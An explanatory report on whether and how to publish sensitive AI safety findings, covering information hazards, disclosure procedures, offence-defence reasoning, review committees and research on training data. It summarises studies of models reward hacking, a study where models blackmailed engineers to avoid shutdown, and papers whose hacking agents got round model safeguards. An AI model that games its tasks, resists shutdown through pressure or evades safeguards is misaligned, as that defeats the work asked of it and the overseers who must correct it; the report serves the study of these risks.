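# Publishing Sensitive AI Safety Work: Disclosure and Anonymity

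## Why some AI safety work is hard to publish

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of it appears in papers and blog posts under the authors' names. A smaller part is hard to publish, either because the text could help someone do damage or because the author could lose a job, face a legal dispute or lose standing among colleagues for publishing it.

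Suppose a researcher at a company that sells access to a large language model finds that one kind of prompt nearly always makes the deployed model drop its safeguards and give detailed help with attacks on computer networks. Customers, researchers at other companies whose models may share the flaw, and criminals would all want to know about it. The company may prefer to keep it secret.

The researcher faces two separate risks. Other people may use the content to do harm, and the employer or someone else may harm the researcher. Both risks are present in this case, but either can occur alone. A professor with a permanent post could publish a working method for removing the safeguards from freely downloadable models without suffering any harm. A contractor who wrote up how a company skipped safety tests it had promised to run would teach attackers nothing, but might never get another contract.

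These obstacles also need different remedies. Removing details that readers could misuse does not help an author whose manager objects to the paper's conclusion, and publishing anonymously does not make those details harder to misuse.

### The basic terms

The risk posed by a paper's content is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A finding can therefore be an information hazard even if it never leads to harm. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, advises in its summaries of the literature that people say "potential information hazard" when they have no specific reason to expect harm.

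Bostrom distinguished several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can use to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it. In the researcher's case, the exact prompts are a data hazard, the insight that such prompts work is an idea hazard, and a headline about the model's weakness is an attention hazard, even if both the prompts and the insight were already on a public forum.

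Bostrom's typology also includes risks to the author. A "knowing-too-much hazard" exists when possessing information makes someone a target or an object of dislike. A "signalling hazard" exists when communicating reveals, or seems to reveal, something about the sender. Bostrom's example is a serious academic who avoids a subject because it attracts crackpots. It is clearer, though, to use "information hazard" only for risks from the content and "risk to the author" for cases like these.

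Dual-use research is research that can be used both to protect and to harm. Much AI research fits that loose definition. The life sciences have a stricter one, which Nonlinear also reproduces, for "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health and safety. The researcher's prompts would meet an AI version of the stricter definition, while a general paper on how language models process instructions would probably meet only the loose one.

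Three further words concern the author. Anonymity means that no one outside a stated circle can link the work to the person who wrote it. Pseudonymity means publishing under a lasting invented name, which can build up a reputation of its own over several pieces of work. Confidentiality is a promise: someone who knows a name or a fact undertakes not to pass it on. An author who confides in a journalist has confidentiality from the journalist and, as long as the promise holds, anonymity towards everyone else. (Employers use the word for a duty that runs the other way, the employee's contractual duty to keep company information private.)

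### Which work is sensitive

A flaw here means any behaviour of an AI system that creates a risk, including safety failures that programmers would not call bugs. Reports of flaws are the most familiar kind of sensitive safety work, but there are other kinds, and the balance between the two risks varies among them.

| Kind of work | What an attacker could use | Why someone may resist publication |
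|---|---|---|
| Flaw reports | The inputs that trigger the flaw | The developer looks careless and may have no fix ready |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with something like a cyberattack | Test tasks, and the techniques that drew out the model's best performance | A bad result can delay or embarrass a launch |
| Threat models, which set out who could cause harm and how | A sorted list of promising attacks | Colleagues may think the list too useful to criminals |
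| Alignment ideas (ways to make systems pursue the goals people intend) that may also speed up capabilities | A method for building stronger systems | The employer may regard the method as a trade secret |
| Incident reports | A sequence of events that others could repeat | Customers, regulators and courts may act on it |
| White papers on a company's conduct | Usually nothing | The company is the subject |

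Threat models are especially hard to publish because the information that tells defenders which attacks to expect can also help attackers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and states might use AI, gives the example of offensive cybersecurity research that uses AI. Trusted organisations could share this research to find vulnerabilities, but wider distribution would be harmful.

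### What openness is for

Machine learning has an unusually strong norm of freely sharing data, algorithms and trained models as well as papers. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) traces this norm to the aims of spreading the benefits of research across society and letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work.

For safety findings, the second aim matters most. Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, universities and civil society groups, argues on its page about publication norms that without peer review researchers find it harder to get feedback and correct errors, and that closed groups fall into groupthink. It also says openness can be especially valuable for high-stakes research, because others can then work on reducing the harm. If the researcher with the dangerous prompt publishes, outsiders can start on a defence and check for themselves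 whether the flaw is real and how far it extends, rather than depend on the judgement of one person or company.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) points out that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) counts this as a risk in its own right, because less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. A decision to withhold research therefore needs a safety justification too.

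One essay that Nonlinear summarises argues that the harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits in the long run. The benefits come early, while the harms build slowly as outside experts lose the chance to point out mistakes and insiders stop having to justify their decisions. The summariser was not fully convinced, noting that the essay gives no examples and that private companies hide their product development without obviously deteriorating internally. That seems a fair objection to the general claim, but it is weaker for safety findings, where the people who bear the risk are often outside the company.

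A company can also use safety as a pretext for withholding work. Partnership on AI's list of worrying scenarios includes a firm that calls its restrictive release policy responsible but really uses it to protect intellectual property. Crootof replies that an organisation can withhold a model and still state what it can do and why it is being withheld, so that others can challenge bad reasons. This works reasonably well for an organisation that wants to be believed, but it does little for an employee whose company would rather not state any reasons.

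Some people hold openness as a basic value and will accept no restriction on publication. For most, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest, the dispute depends on more specific beliefs. People disagree about how bad misuse would be compared with concentrated power. They also disagree about whether restriction works, since another group may build and release the same thing, and a delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare defences. Finally, they disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which determines whether it is worth building procedures for restricting publication early. Whittlestone and Ovadya also observe that full openness was never quite the default, because few laboratories always publish enough code and data for others to replicate their work easily.

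*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) found that participants in its discussions still disagreed about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional.

### From GPT-2 to the impact statements

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked in 2018 whether researchers should delay or withhold some AI findings for security reasons, and noted that when they did withhold results, it was usually to protect intellectual property. The question became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. According to Crootof, some commentators accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". Some people still followed OpenAI's lead. Connor Leahy, working independently, replicated the withheld model and planned to release it,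 but decided not to because he wanted to help establish norms.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. It also let technical reviewers flag papers for a separate team of ethics reviewers.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times.

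Counting synonyms is a crude way to measure candour, and the dataset leaves out rejected papers. Still, one would expect this positive slant when authors describe the dangers of their own work to the people deciding whether to accept it. Ashurst and colleagues list the incentive to downplay harms among the problems, though they also found some authors who took the task seriously and investigated it at length.

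NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. The checklist is still in use, and accepted papers reproduce it at the back, as *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) does. Under its terms, the conference will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but answering "No" is generally not a ground for rejection. Other venues adopted parts of the idea. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) notes that the computer vision conference CVPR "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

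### The six recommendations of 2021

Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (May 2021) makes six recommendations for three groups. It resulted from two years of workshops and consultations.

Researchers should say more in their papers about the contribution and motivation, the likely downstream consequences, and the computing power used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify harmful ones. As part of peer review, conferences and journals should judge how well a paper engages with its consequences. They should also set up a separate process in which experts from several fields decide what to do about risky papers. These experts could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code access for vetted people only.

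According to Partnership on AI, researchers may keep quiet about risks because they fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, being scooped during a long review, or facing a public backlash. Its advice to commend researchers who disclose risks responds to these fears. For the same reason, it warns conferences against judging a paper only by the risks its authors list, since that would teach authors to list fewer. It also acknowledges that a frank section on misuse could become a "roadmap" for malicious readers, and suggests that authors could submit such a section for review and redact it before publication.

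Parts of this programme now exist, but that does not prove the white paper influenced them, because NeurIPS had begun its ethics review before the paper appeared. According to the conference's call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers only advise, while the ordinary programme committee alone decides on acceptance and rarely rejects papers for gross ethical violations.

The best evidence on whether such review changes research comes from another conference, ICLR, which makes rejected submissions public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with ethics flags; the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then traced rejected or withdrawn papers to later public versions and confirmed 446 resubmissions by hand. Of these, 217 had no observable change relevant to the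 concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and 76 (17%) had changes to methods or procedures. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

The method does not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so the true effect may be larger. The flags also cover issues like fairness and privacy, so the figure is weak evidence about dangerous findings in particular. But Nishi and colleagues note that authors have usually finished their experiments by the time a reviewer objects, and this problem applies at least as strongly to dangerous findings. Five years after Partnership on AI asked research leaders for earlier review, Nishi and colleagues were still proposing that conferences introduce an early ethics submission.

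Nobody appears to have measured how far research leaders followed the advice to commend people who report risks.

### Procedures that ask for a name

Anyone who wants to handle a dangerous finding responsibly is soon asked to identify themselves. Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the discoverer of a flaw tells those who can fix it before informing the public. Partnership on AI notes that in AI it is often unclear whom to tell, because no company can fix people's willingness to believe a fake video. Where a system does have an owner, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its main track handbook to follow that owner's disclosure procedure if they expose a security vulnerability.

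The same handbook requires the names of all authors by the abstract deadline, along with an up-to-date public profile listing each author's current affiliations. The conference uses these to hide a submission from reviewers who share an affiliation with an author, which would keep the paper from the researcher's own colleagues during review. Reviewers generally do not see the names, but the organisers do, and an author who leaves an employer off the profile risks rejection.

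The researcher with the dangerous prompt works for the system's owner, so following the procedure means identifying oneself to the party most likely to object. An anonymous report avoids this, but the developer may then have no one to ask how the flaw works, and nobody knows whom to tell if the fix fails. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the author had the access the report describes.

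## Judging whether a finding is dangerous to publish

Before deciding whom to tell or whether to sign the work, a researcher has to estimate what publishing a sensitive finding would do. The researcher with the dangerous prompt can't judge this just from knowing that criminals could use it, because the people who could fix the flaw would learn from it too.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose comparing how much a piece of knowledge helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. They take the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending.

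Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limit their framework to intentional misuse, leaving out the benefits of openness for science, the economy and public oversight of laboratories. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing, and they call their framework one input to the decision.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publishing a finding doesn't help attackers who would have learned it anyway, whether by working it out themselves or by hearing it from other attackers.

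People who would misuse a finding might also learn it from another research group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell authors to ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every group could excuse publishing by saying that another group would do it anyway. But if an author knows that a rival will publish the same prompt next week, waiting protects almost nobody.

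How dangerous a finding is also depends on whether attackers can use it. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without a large investment and other expertise. Defensive work can help attackers too, since the design of a detection system may show them what to avoid.

The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A working prompt helps even people with very little skill, because almost anyone can paste it into a chat window. An explanation of why the prompt works helps a smaller, more skilled group. Code helps weaker attackers most, because stronger ones could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model is most useful to people who couldn't afford to train their own.

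It also matters whether defenders would have made the discovery anyway and whether they can use it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. The benefit of publishing also depends on how many more people would then work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how fast it would spread.

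A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Sometimes detecting an attack is enough to stop or deter it. Even a good solution can spread slowly. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, but replacing everyone's door locks takes a long time.

The severity of the possible misuse is of limited help in deciding whether to publish. A more serious flaw increases both the benefit of a good decision to publish and the harm of a bad one.

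### Why software security may be a poor guide

Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security in the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. The critics argued for more openness. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that generates fake news, arguing that criminals could easily build their own and that defenders needed something to study. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several months.

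Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also often find software flaws themselves, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less.

In other fields, defenders can do less with a published finding. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

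Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often resembles these fields more than it resembles software, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can patch.

Automatic detection has limits. Grover's developers found that when they used a detector to filter the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring ordinary phone calls and accepting false alarms.

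Defenders may also need the publication less than attackers do, because they are often large technology companies whose own researchers could well make the discovery. Some attackers, such as certain governments, could too, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all attackers by the most capable ones. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

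Shevlane and Dafoe argue from the properties of the field and did not measure misuse after publication. Most of their AI examples concern fake text and fake voices. For the dangerous prompt, their framework's answer depends on how people get the model. If everyone uses the model through the company's servers, the company can block the prompt, much as it would patch a website, although that may leave the underlying weakness in place. If people can download the model, nobody can recall the copies, and the flaw looks more like the master key.

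### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that criminals will use the company's model in a serious network attack in the next year, because they already know some weaker prompts of the same kind. The researcher's prompt works better, and if criminals get it, the chance rises by 8 percentage points. Publication would also push developers to work on a fix, which would stop the older prompts as well.

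What attackers learn from publication adds 8 points to the 30% chance of misuse, however well developers can fix the flaw. If developers can fix it properly, publication also removes 15 points, and the chance falls to 30 + 8 − 15 = 23%. If they can barely fix it, publication removes only 1 point, and the chance rises to 30 + 8 − 1 = 37%.

The calculation so far assumes that criminals would never have found the prompt by themselves. Let *r* be the probability that they would have, and *b* the number of points that a fix removes. Staying silent then prevents only part of the expected 8-point rise, and the expected net effect of publishing is 8 × (1 − *r*) − *b* points.

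| Chance that attackers find the prompt themselves | Fixable flaw (*b* = 15) | Barely fixable flaw (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7 points | +7 points |
| 50% | −11 points | +3 points |
| 90% | −14.2 points | −0.2 points |

A higher chance of rediscovery always strengthens the case for publishing. For the barely fixable flaw, though, the benefit of publishing matches the harm only when that chance, *r*, reaches 87.5%, and even at 90% the net gain is tiny.

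Rediscovery by defenders has the opposite effect. If the company had a 60% chance of finding and fixing the flaw without publication, publishing would add only 40% of the 15 points, or 6. Publishing the fixable flaw would now raise the risk by 2 points (again assuming that criminals wouldn't find it). A private report could make a fix even more likely, which is why researchers often notify developers before they publish.

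Authors won't know these numbers so exactly in practice. If the 3-point rise in the table could be off by 5 points in either direction, the calculation doesn't even settle whether publication does harm. But it does show where more investigation would help. Here, an afternoon finding out whether a fix is possible would be more useful than another week refining the estimate of 8.

### Alignment ideas that may speed up capabilities

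An alignment idea can do harm without any attacker, because competent, well-meaning developers may use it to build stronger systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover people who use research carelessly, but alignment researchers have mostly debated this problem in their own terms, on public forums.

Some AI safety researchers think their colleagues should publish almost nothing about how AI works. In their view, researchers must solve alignment before others build a superhuman system, so an idea is only worth publishing if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Few ideas would meet that standard, because many more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and insights into how neural networks work help them too.

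They argue that drawing attention to an idea can still speed up its use, even if the idea is already public. They also think a single post matters, because the overall risk comes from many small contributions. They would share ideas only in private, among trusted alignment researchers, though they admit that hardly any infrastructure exists for this.

One reply is that obscure ideas rarely spread. Most papers get few readers and fewer citations. Turning a theoretical idea into something that works usually takes months and often requires further insights, so engineers sensibly ignore theory until they see an impressive demonstration. If so, a theorist without a large following could publish most things safely. The exceptions would be impressive demonstrations and any result that directly makes systems more capable.

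An obscure paper is unlikely to reach the average engineer, but it is more likely to reach the few people looking for the next big idea, who read obscure work because they already know roughly what they need. The paper may also not stay obscure. If the author becomes famous or later releases a striking demonstration, people will go back to the earlier papers, especially if the ideas turn out to matter.

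Another reply is that secrecy hinders safety work. The people who build an advanced system can use an alignment method only if they have heard of it. Other researchers need to see it to check it and build on it, newcomers need published work to learn from, and many researchers can't get funding without showing their work.

The two replies don't fit together very well, because work that is too obscure to help capabilities may also be too obscure to help safety. Anyone who relies on both has to explain how an idea will reach people who would use it for safety without reaching people who would use it for capabilities.

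A stricter proposal would let researchers call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it raises capabilities more than a typical conference paper does, works in real systems at scale, is little known in the field and has no particular benefit for safety. This would stop people from using the label to make ordinary work sound important. But it could miss a crucial component that does nothing impressive until someone invents the other parts.

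All of these arguments depend on guesses about how ideas spread, so publishing by default seems reasonable for theory that is far from any working system. The case for silence is much stronger when a result would directly improve current models. Even then, the silence can be temporary, with the author holding the result back while testing on a limited problem whether it has that effect.

### Threat models in training data

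Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, which can include forum posts that hardly anyone read, so a finding can end up in training data even if it is published somewhere obscure. Some people therefore worry that a published account of how an AI system might misbehave could make later systems more likely to behave that way.

They rely mainly on an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on descriptions of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

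Hu and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents. One set, with 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), described a fictional Claude that cheats in this way whenever it can. The other, with 92.3 million tokens, described a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. They then continued training several models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

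Training on the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model of an internal series. Training on the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One model in the internal series showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

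The Haiku models then went through several versions of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This removed nearly all of the increase in the most worrying behaviour, such as deception. In one version, deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Some milder effects also persisted, including small increases in reward hacking that may be partly noise.

Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary and see no immediate danger for current models. They used a great many documents and made them unusually influential by putting them all at the end of the initial training. Most of the change came within roughly the first 59 million tokens, but that is still hundreds of long books, far more than any author would write about one threat model.

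In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. To test the models, they wrote scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users intended.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, topics the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
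|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| With most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Those about misaligned AI had a small effect on the topics they covered and none on other topics. After further training, the model given these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect that lasted.

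The filtering result suggests that existing text about AI does make models worse, which is less comfortable for people who write about AI risk. But the filter also removed fiction and general discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show how much the safety research contributed.

Tice and colleagues used small models and tests with only two choices, and they could not afford to repeat each training run. They also generated thousands of added documents for each test question on the covered topics, far more coverage than any real threat model gets.

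Anthropic now thinks something similar happened to its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic attributes this behaviour in Claude Opus 4 mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

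Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, written for general readers, also blames a gap in later training. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training was chat without tool use, which did not prepare the model for tasks that involve tools. This makes the findings of Hu and colleagues less reassuring, because later training can reduce the effect of bad examples only if developers train for the right situations.

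For most authors, the risk that models will be trained on their paper is a weak reason not to publish it. One paper adds very little text to the training data, and developers influence a model far more than authors do through what they filter, what they add and how they train it afterwards. If nobody publishes a threat model, developers outside a small private circle can't train against it.

The concern is stronger for a threat that is new, hard to think of and catastrophic if it happened. Tice and colleagues also see a case for filtering some material, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor their models. An author with such a finding could publish the general point and share the details privately with developers.

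### What authors of hacking agents report

Authors who recognise that their work could help attackers often do little about it. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced a language-model agent for breaking into computer systems, usually to test their defences. They found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 by following citations to two early papers, one of which they wrote.

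Each paper was scored on eleven points taken from an established set of ethical principles for computing research and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Thirty-one papers (57%) mentioned dual use, and any mention counted as recognising it. Nineteen of these gave a concrete example or consequence.

To count as taking a concrete countermeasure, a paper had to report at least one of the following:

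- telling a vendor about a newly discovered vulnerability
- telling a model's provider about a way around its safeguards
- withholding code, or restricting access to it, for stated security reasons
- giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models

Only 8 of the 54 papers (15%) took a concrete countermeasure, while 31 recognised dual use. Happe and Cito describe this gap as roughly four to one, but only seven of the 8 are among the 31, and the other never mentioned dual use. Counting general security advice as well raises the totals to 17 of all 54 papers and 16 of the 31.

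Forty-nine papers (91%) described some protection for their own experiments, such as isolating the agent from other systems or having a person approve its actions. Nine papers got round a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the provider. Recognising dual use didn't stop authors from releasing their work. Of the 27 papers that published code or offensive prompts, 19 recognised it, compared with 12 of the other 27.

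The audit covers what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. Some may have warned a company privately, and 23 papers don't state whether the code was available. Happe and Cito tried a very generous count. They treated unexplained withholding and general advice as countermeasures, and protecting the experiment as recognising dual use. This gave 38 papers with countermeasures and 52 with recognition, which narrowed the gap a great deal but didn't close it.

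Only one person, Happe, coded all the papers, discussing difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers as a check, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements. Most of the papers reused known attacks, so their authors had no new vulnerability to report. The results concern one unusually hazardous kind of research and may not hold for AI safety work in general.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new conference rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger.

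### Questions to answer in writing

Happe and Cito would rather ask authors which concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm they accept. For work that authors withhold, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for a documented, logged decision that others can contest. An author preparing for either decision should be able to answer these questions on paper:

1. Who could cause harm with this finding, and what would it let them do that they can't do now?
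2. How likely are they to discover it themselves, leaving aside other researchers who might publish it?
3. Which part would help them most: the general idea, the detailed results, the code or a working tool?
4. Who could fix the flaw or protect people from it, and do they already know about it?
5. Does a fix exist, how quickly would it spread, and which copies of the system would it never reach?
6. Could the work make AI systems more capable, and would it do so directly or only after much more research?
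7. Does it describe a new kind of AI misbehaviour in detail that developers should keep out of training data?
8. How would the answers change if someone used the finding with a much stronger model?
9. What would other researchers and the public lose if the work stayed private?
10. What has the author already done to reduce the harm, and what harm would remain after publication?

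## Deciding who should review the decision

An author can answer all ten of those questions honestly and still be wrong. If several teams have made the same discovery, it becomes public as soon as one of them misjudges the danger and publishes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups of people who could each do something that affects all the others. They show that when each person relies on their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, even if everyone wants what is best for the group. Every estimate of the harm contains some error, and whoever acts is likely to be someone who has underestimated it. The larger the group, the more its most optimistic member is likely to underestimate the harm.

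*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares that curse with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

### Ten teams with the same finding

Suppose ten teams independently find a prompt that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

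Suppose each team asks three reviewers and publishes only if at least two call the prompt safe. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a team makes the wrong decision with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Across ten teams, the chance that somebody publishes falls to about 7%.

This only works if the reviewers make different mistakes. Three colleagues who read the same papers and rely on the same test result may all make the same mistake. If they always do, three reviewers are no better than one, and the risk goes back up to 40%. The table also includes an intermediate case, where 2 of each reviewer's 5 percentage points of error come from something that misleads all three. The last column assumes that reviewers are as likely to mistake a safe finding for a dangerous one as the reverse.

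| How each team decides | Chance that at least one of ten teams publishes a dangerous finding | Chance that a given team withholds a safe finding |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40% | 5% |
| Two of three reviewers, independent errors | 7% | 0.7% |
| Two of three reviewers, partly shared errors | 21% | 2.3% |
| Two of three reviewers, fully shared errors | 40% | 5% |
| All three reviewers, independent errors | 0.1% | 14% |

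Requiring all three reviewers to agree prevents almost all dangerous publications, but it lets the most pessimistic reviewer decide for everyone. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe finding, three reviewers will block about one safe finding in seven, and ten will block about 40%.

False alarms are probably more common than that, because a reviewer who approves a harmful paper can expect blame, while hardly anyone will miss a useful paper that never appeared. If reviewers wrongly object to 30% of safe findings, the two-of-three rule withholds 22% of them, and requiring unanimous approval withholds 66%.

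### How far to defer to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They might talk to the others first, hold a vote or defer to what most of the group thinks.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. This weakens their case, though people tend to remember the mavericks who turned out to be right.

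*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a different objection, that people who know they are fallible can correct for the curse by themselves. If a team knows that nine others have studied the same prompt and decided not to publish, it should take this as strong evidence of danger, because if the prompt were safe, all nine would have misjudged it. But researchers rarely know how many others have a finding. Silence might mean that nine teams have judged the prompt dangerous, or that nobody else has found it. If every team waits for the others, even a safe finding may never be published.

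Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that an author can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. This is a good reason to get a second opinion before publishing, but a weaker reason for long delays, because users stay exposed to a flaw while reviewers argue about it. For most findings, a quick review by three people, with two votes needed to publish, seems a sensible compromise.

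### The ECAISA committee

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a more formal procedure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, as part of a code called ECAISA (Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment). Under the code, a committee meets whenever researchers want to restrict access to part of their work. It includes at least the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject.

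A company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. It still needs a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims used to justify deploying a system or making a governance decision, the code requires review by a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research on people.

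The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the misuse, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the harm?
4. Which of the code's four levels of release applies?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will a committee reconsider the restriction?

A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. For the dangerous prompt, the fifth answer might be "three months from now, or when the developer confirms a fix, whichever comes first".

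The committee then publishes a log entry with the level of release, the date for reconsidering it, the categories of material withheld and the names of the members who signed, but keeps the withheld material private. Anyone can appeal through a public correction channel, for example by arguing that the restriction is too broad, that the threat model doesn't support it, that the committee wasn't independent enough or that the review date has passed. A second committee, at least half of whose members must be new, then reviews the case.

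Navaie wants named signatories so that people who object have someone specific to question. This is a problem if the principal investigator needs to stay anonymous.

The main limitation is that the committee meets only when somebody wants to restrict something. A team that wrongly believes its finding is safe never calls a meeting, so the procedure does little about the unilateralist's curse. It is much better suited to stopping people from using "information hazard" as an excuse for secrecy. It also doesn't specify how to settle disagreements between members, although a majority rule and a single veto can give very different results. A log entry can also be a small hazard, since attackers can learn where to look from an entry like "prompts withheld, network attacks".

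Navaie describes ECAISA as a proposal and "not a validated intervention". The paper reports a small test in which coders scored eight well-known alignment papers against the code's principles, but the test did not involve the committee. A trial with a conference, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages. Navaie expects laboratories to be reluctant to adopt the code first, because they would take on burdens that their competitors avoid, and suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could require it instead.

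### What organisations have done

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

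MIRI's researchers couldn't tell in advance whether an idea would help only with alignment. They contrasted interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors that nobody will ever use to make a computer faster, with probability theory, which was central to how people invented modern machine learning. MIRI would happily have spread ideas like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but it was much less sure about spreading ideas like probability theory, and it thought it might take a very long time to tell which kind it had.

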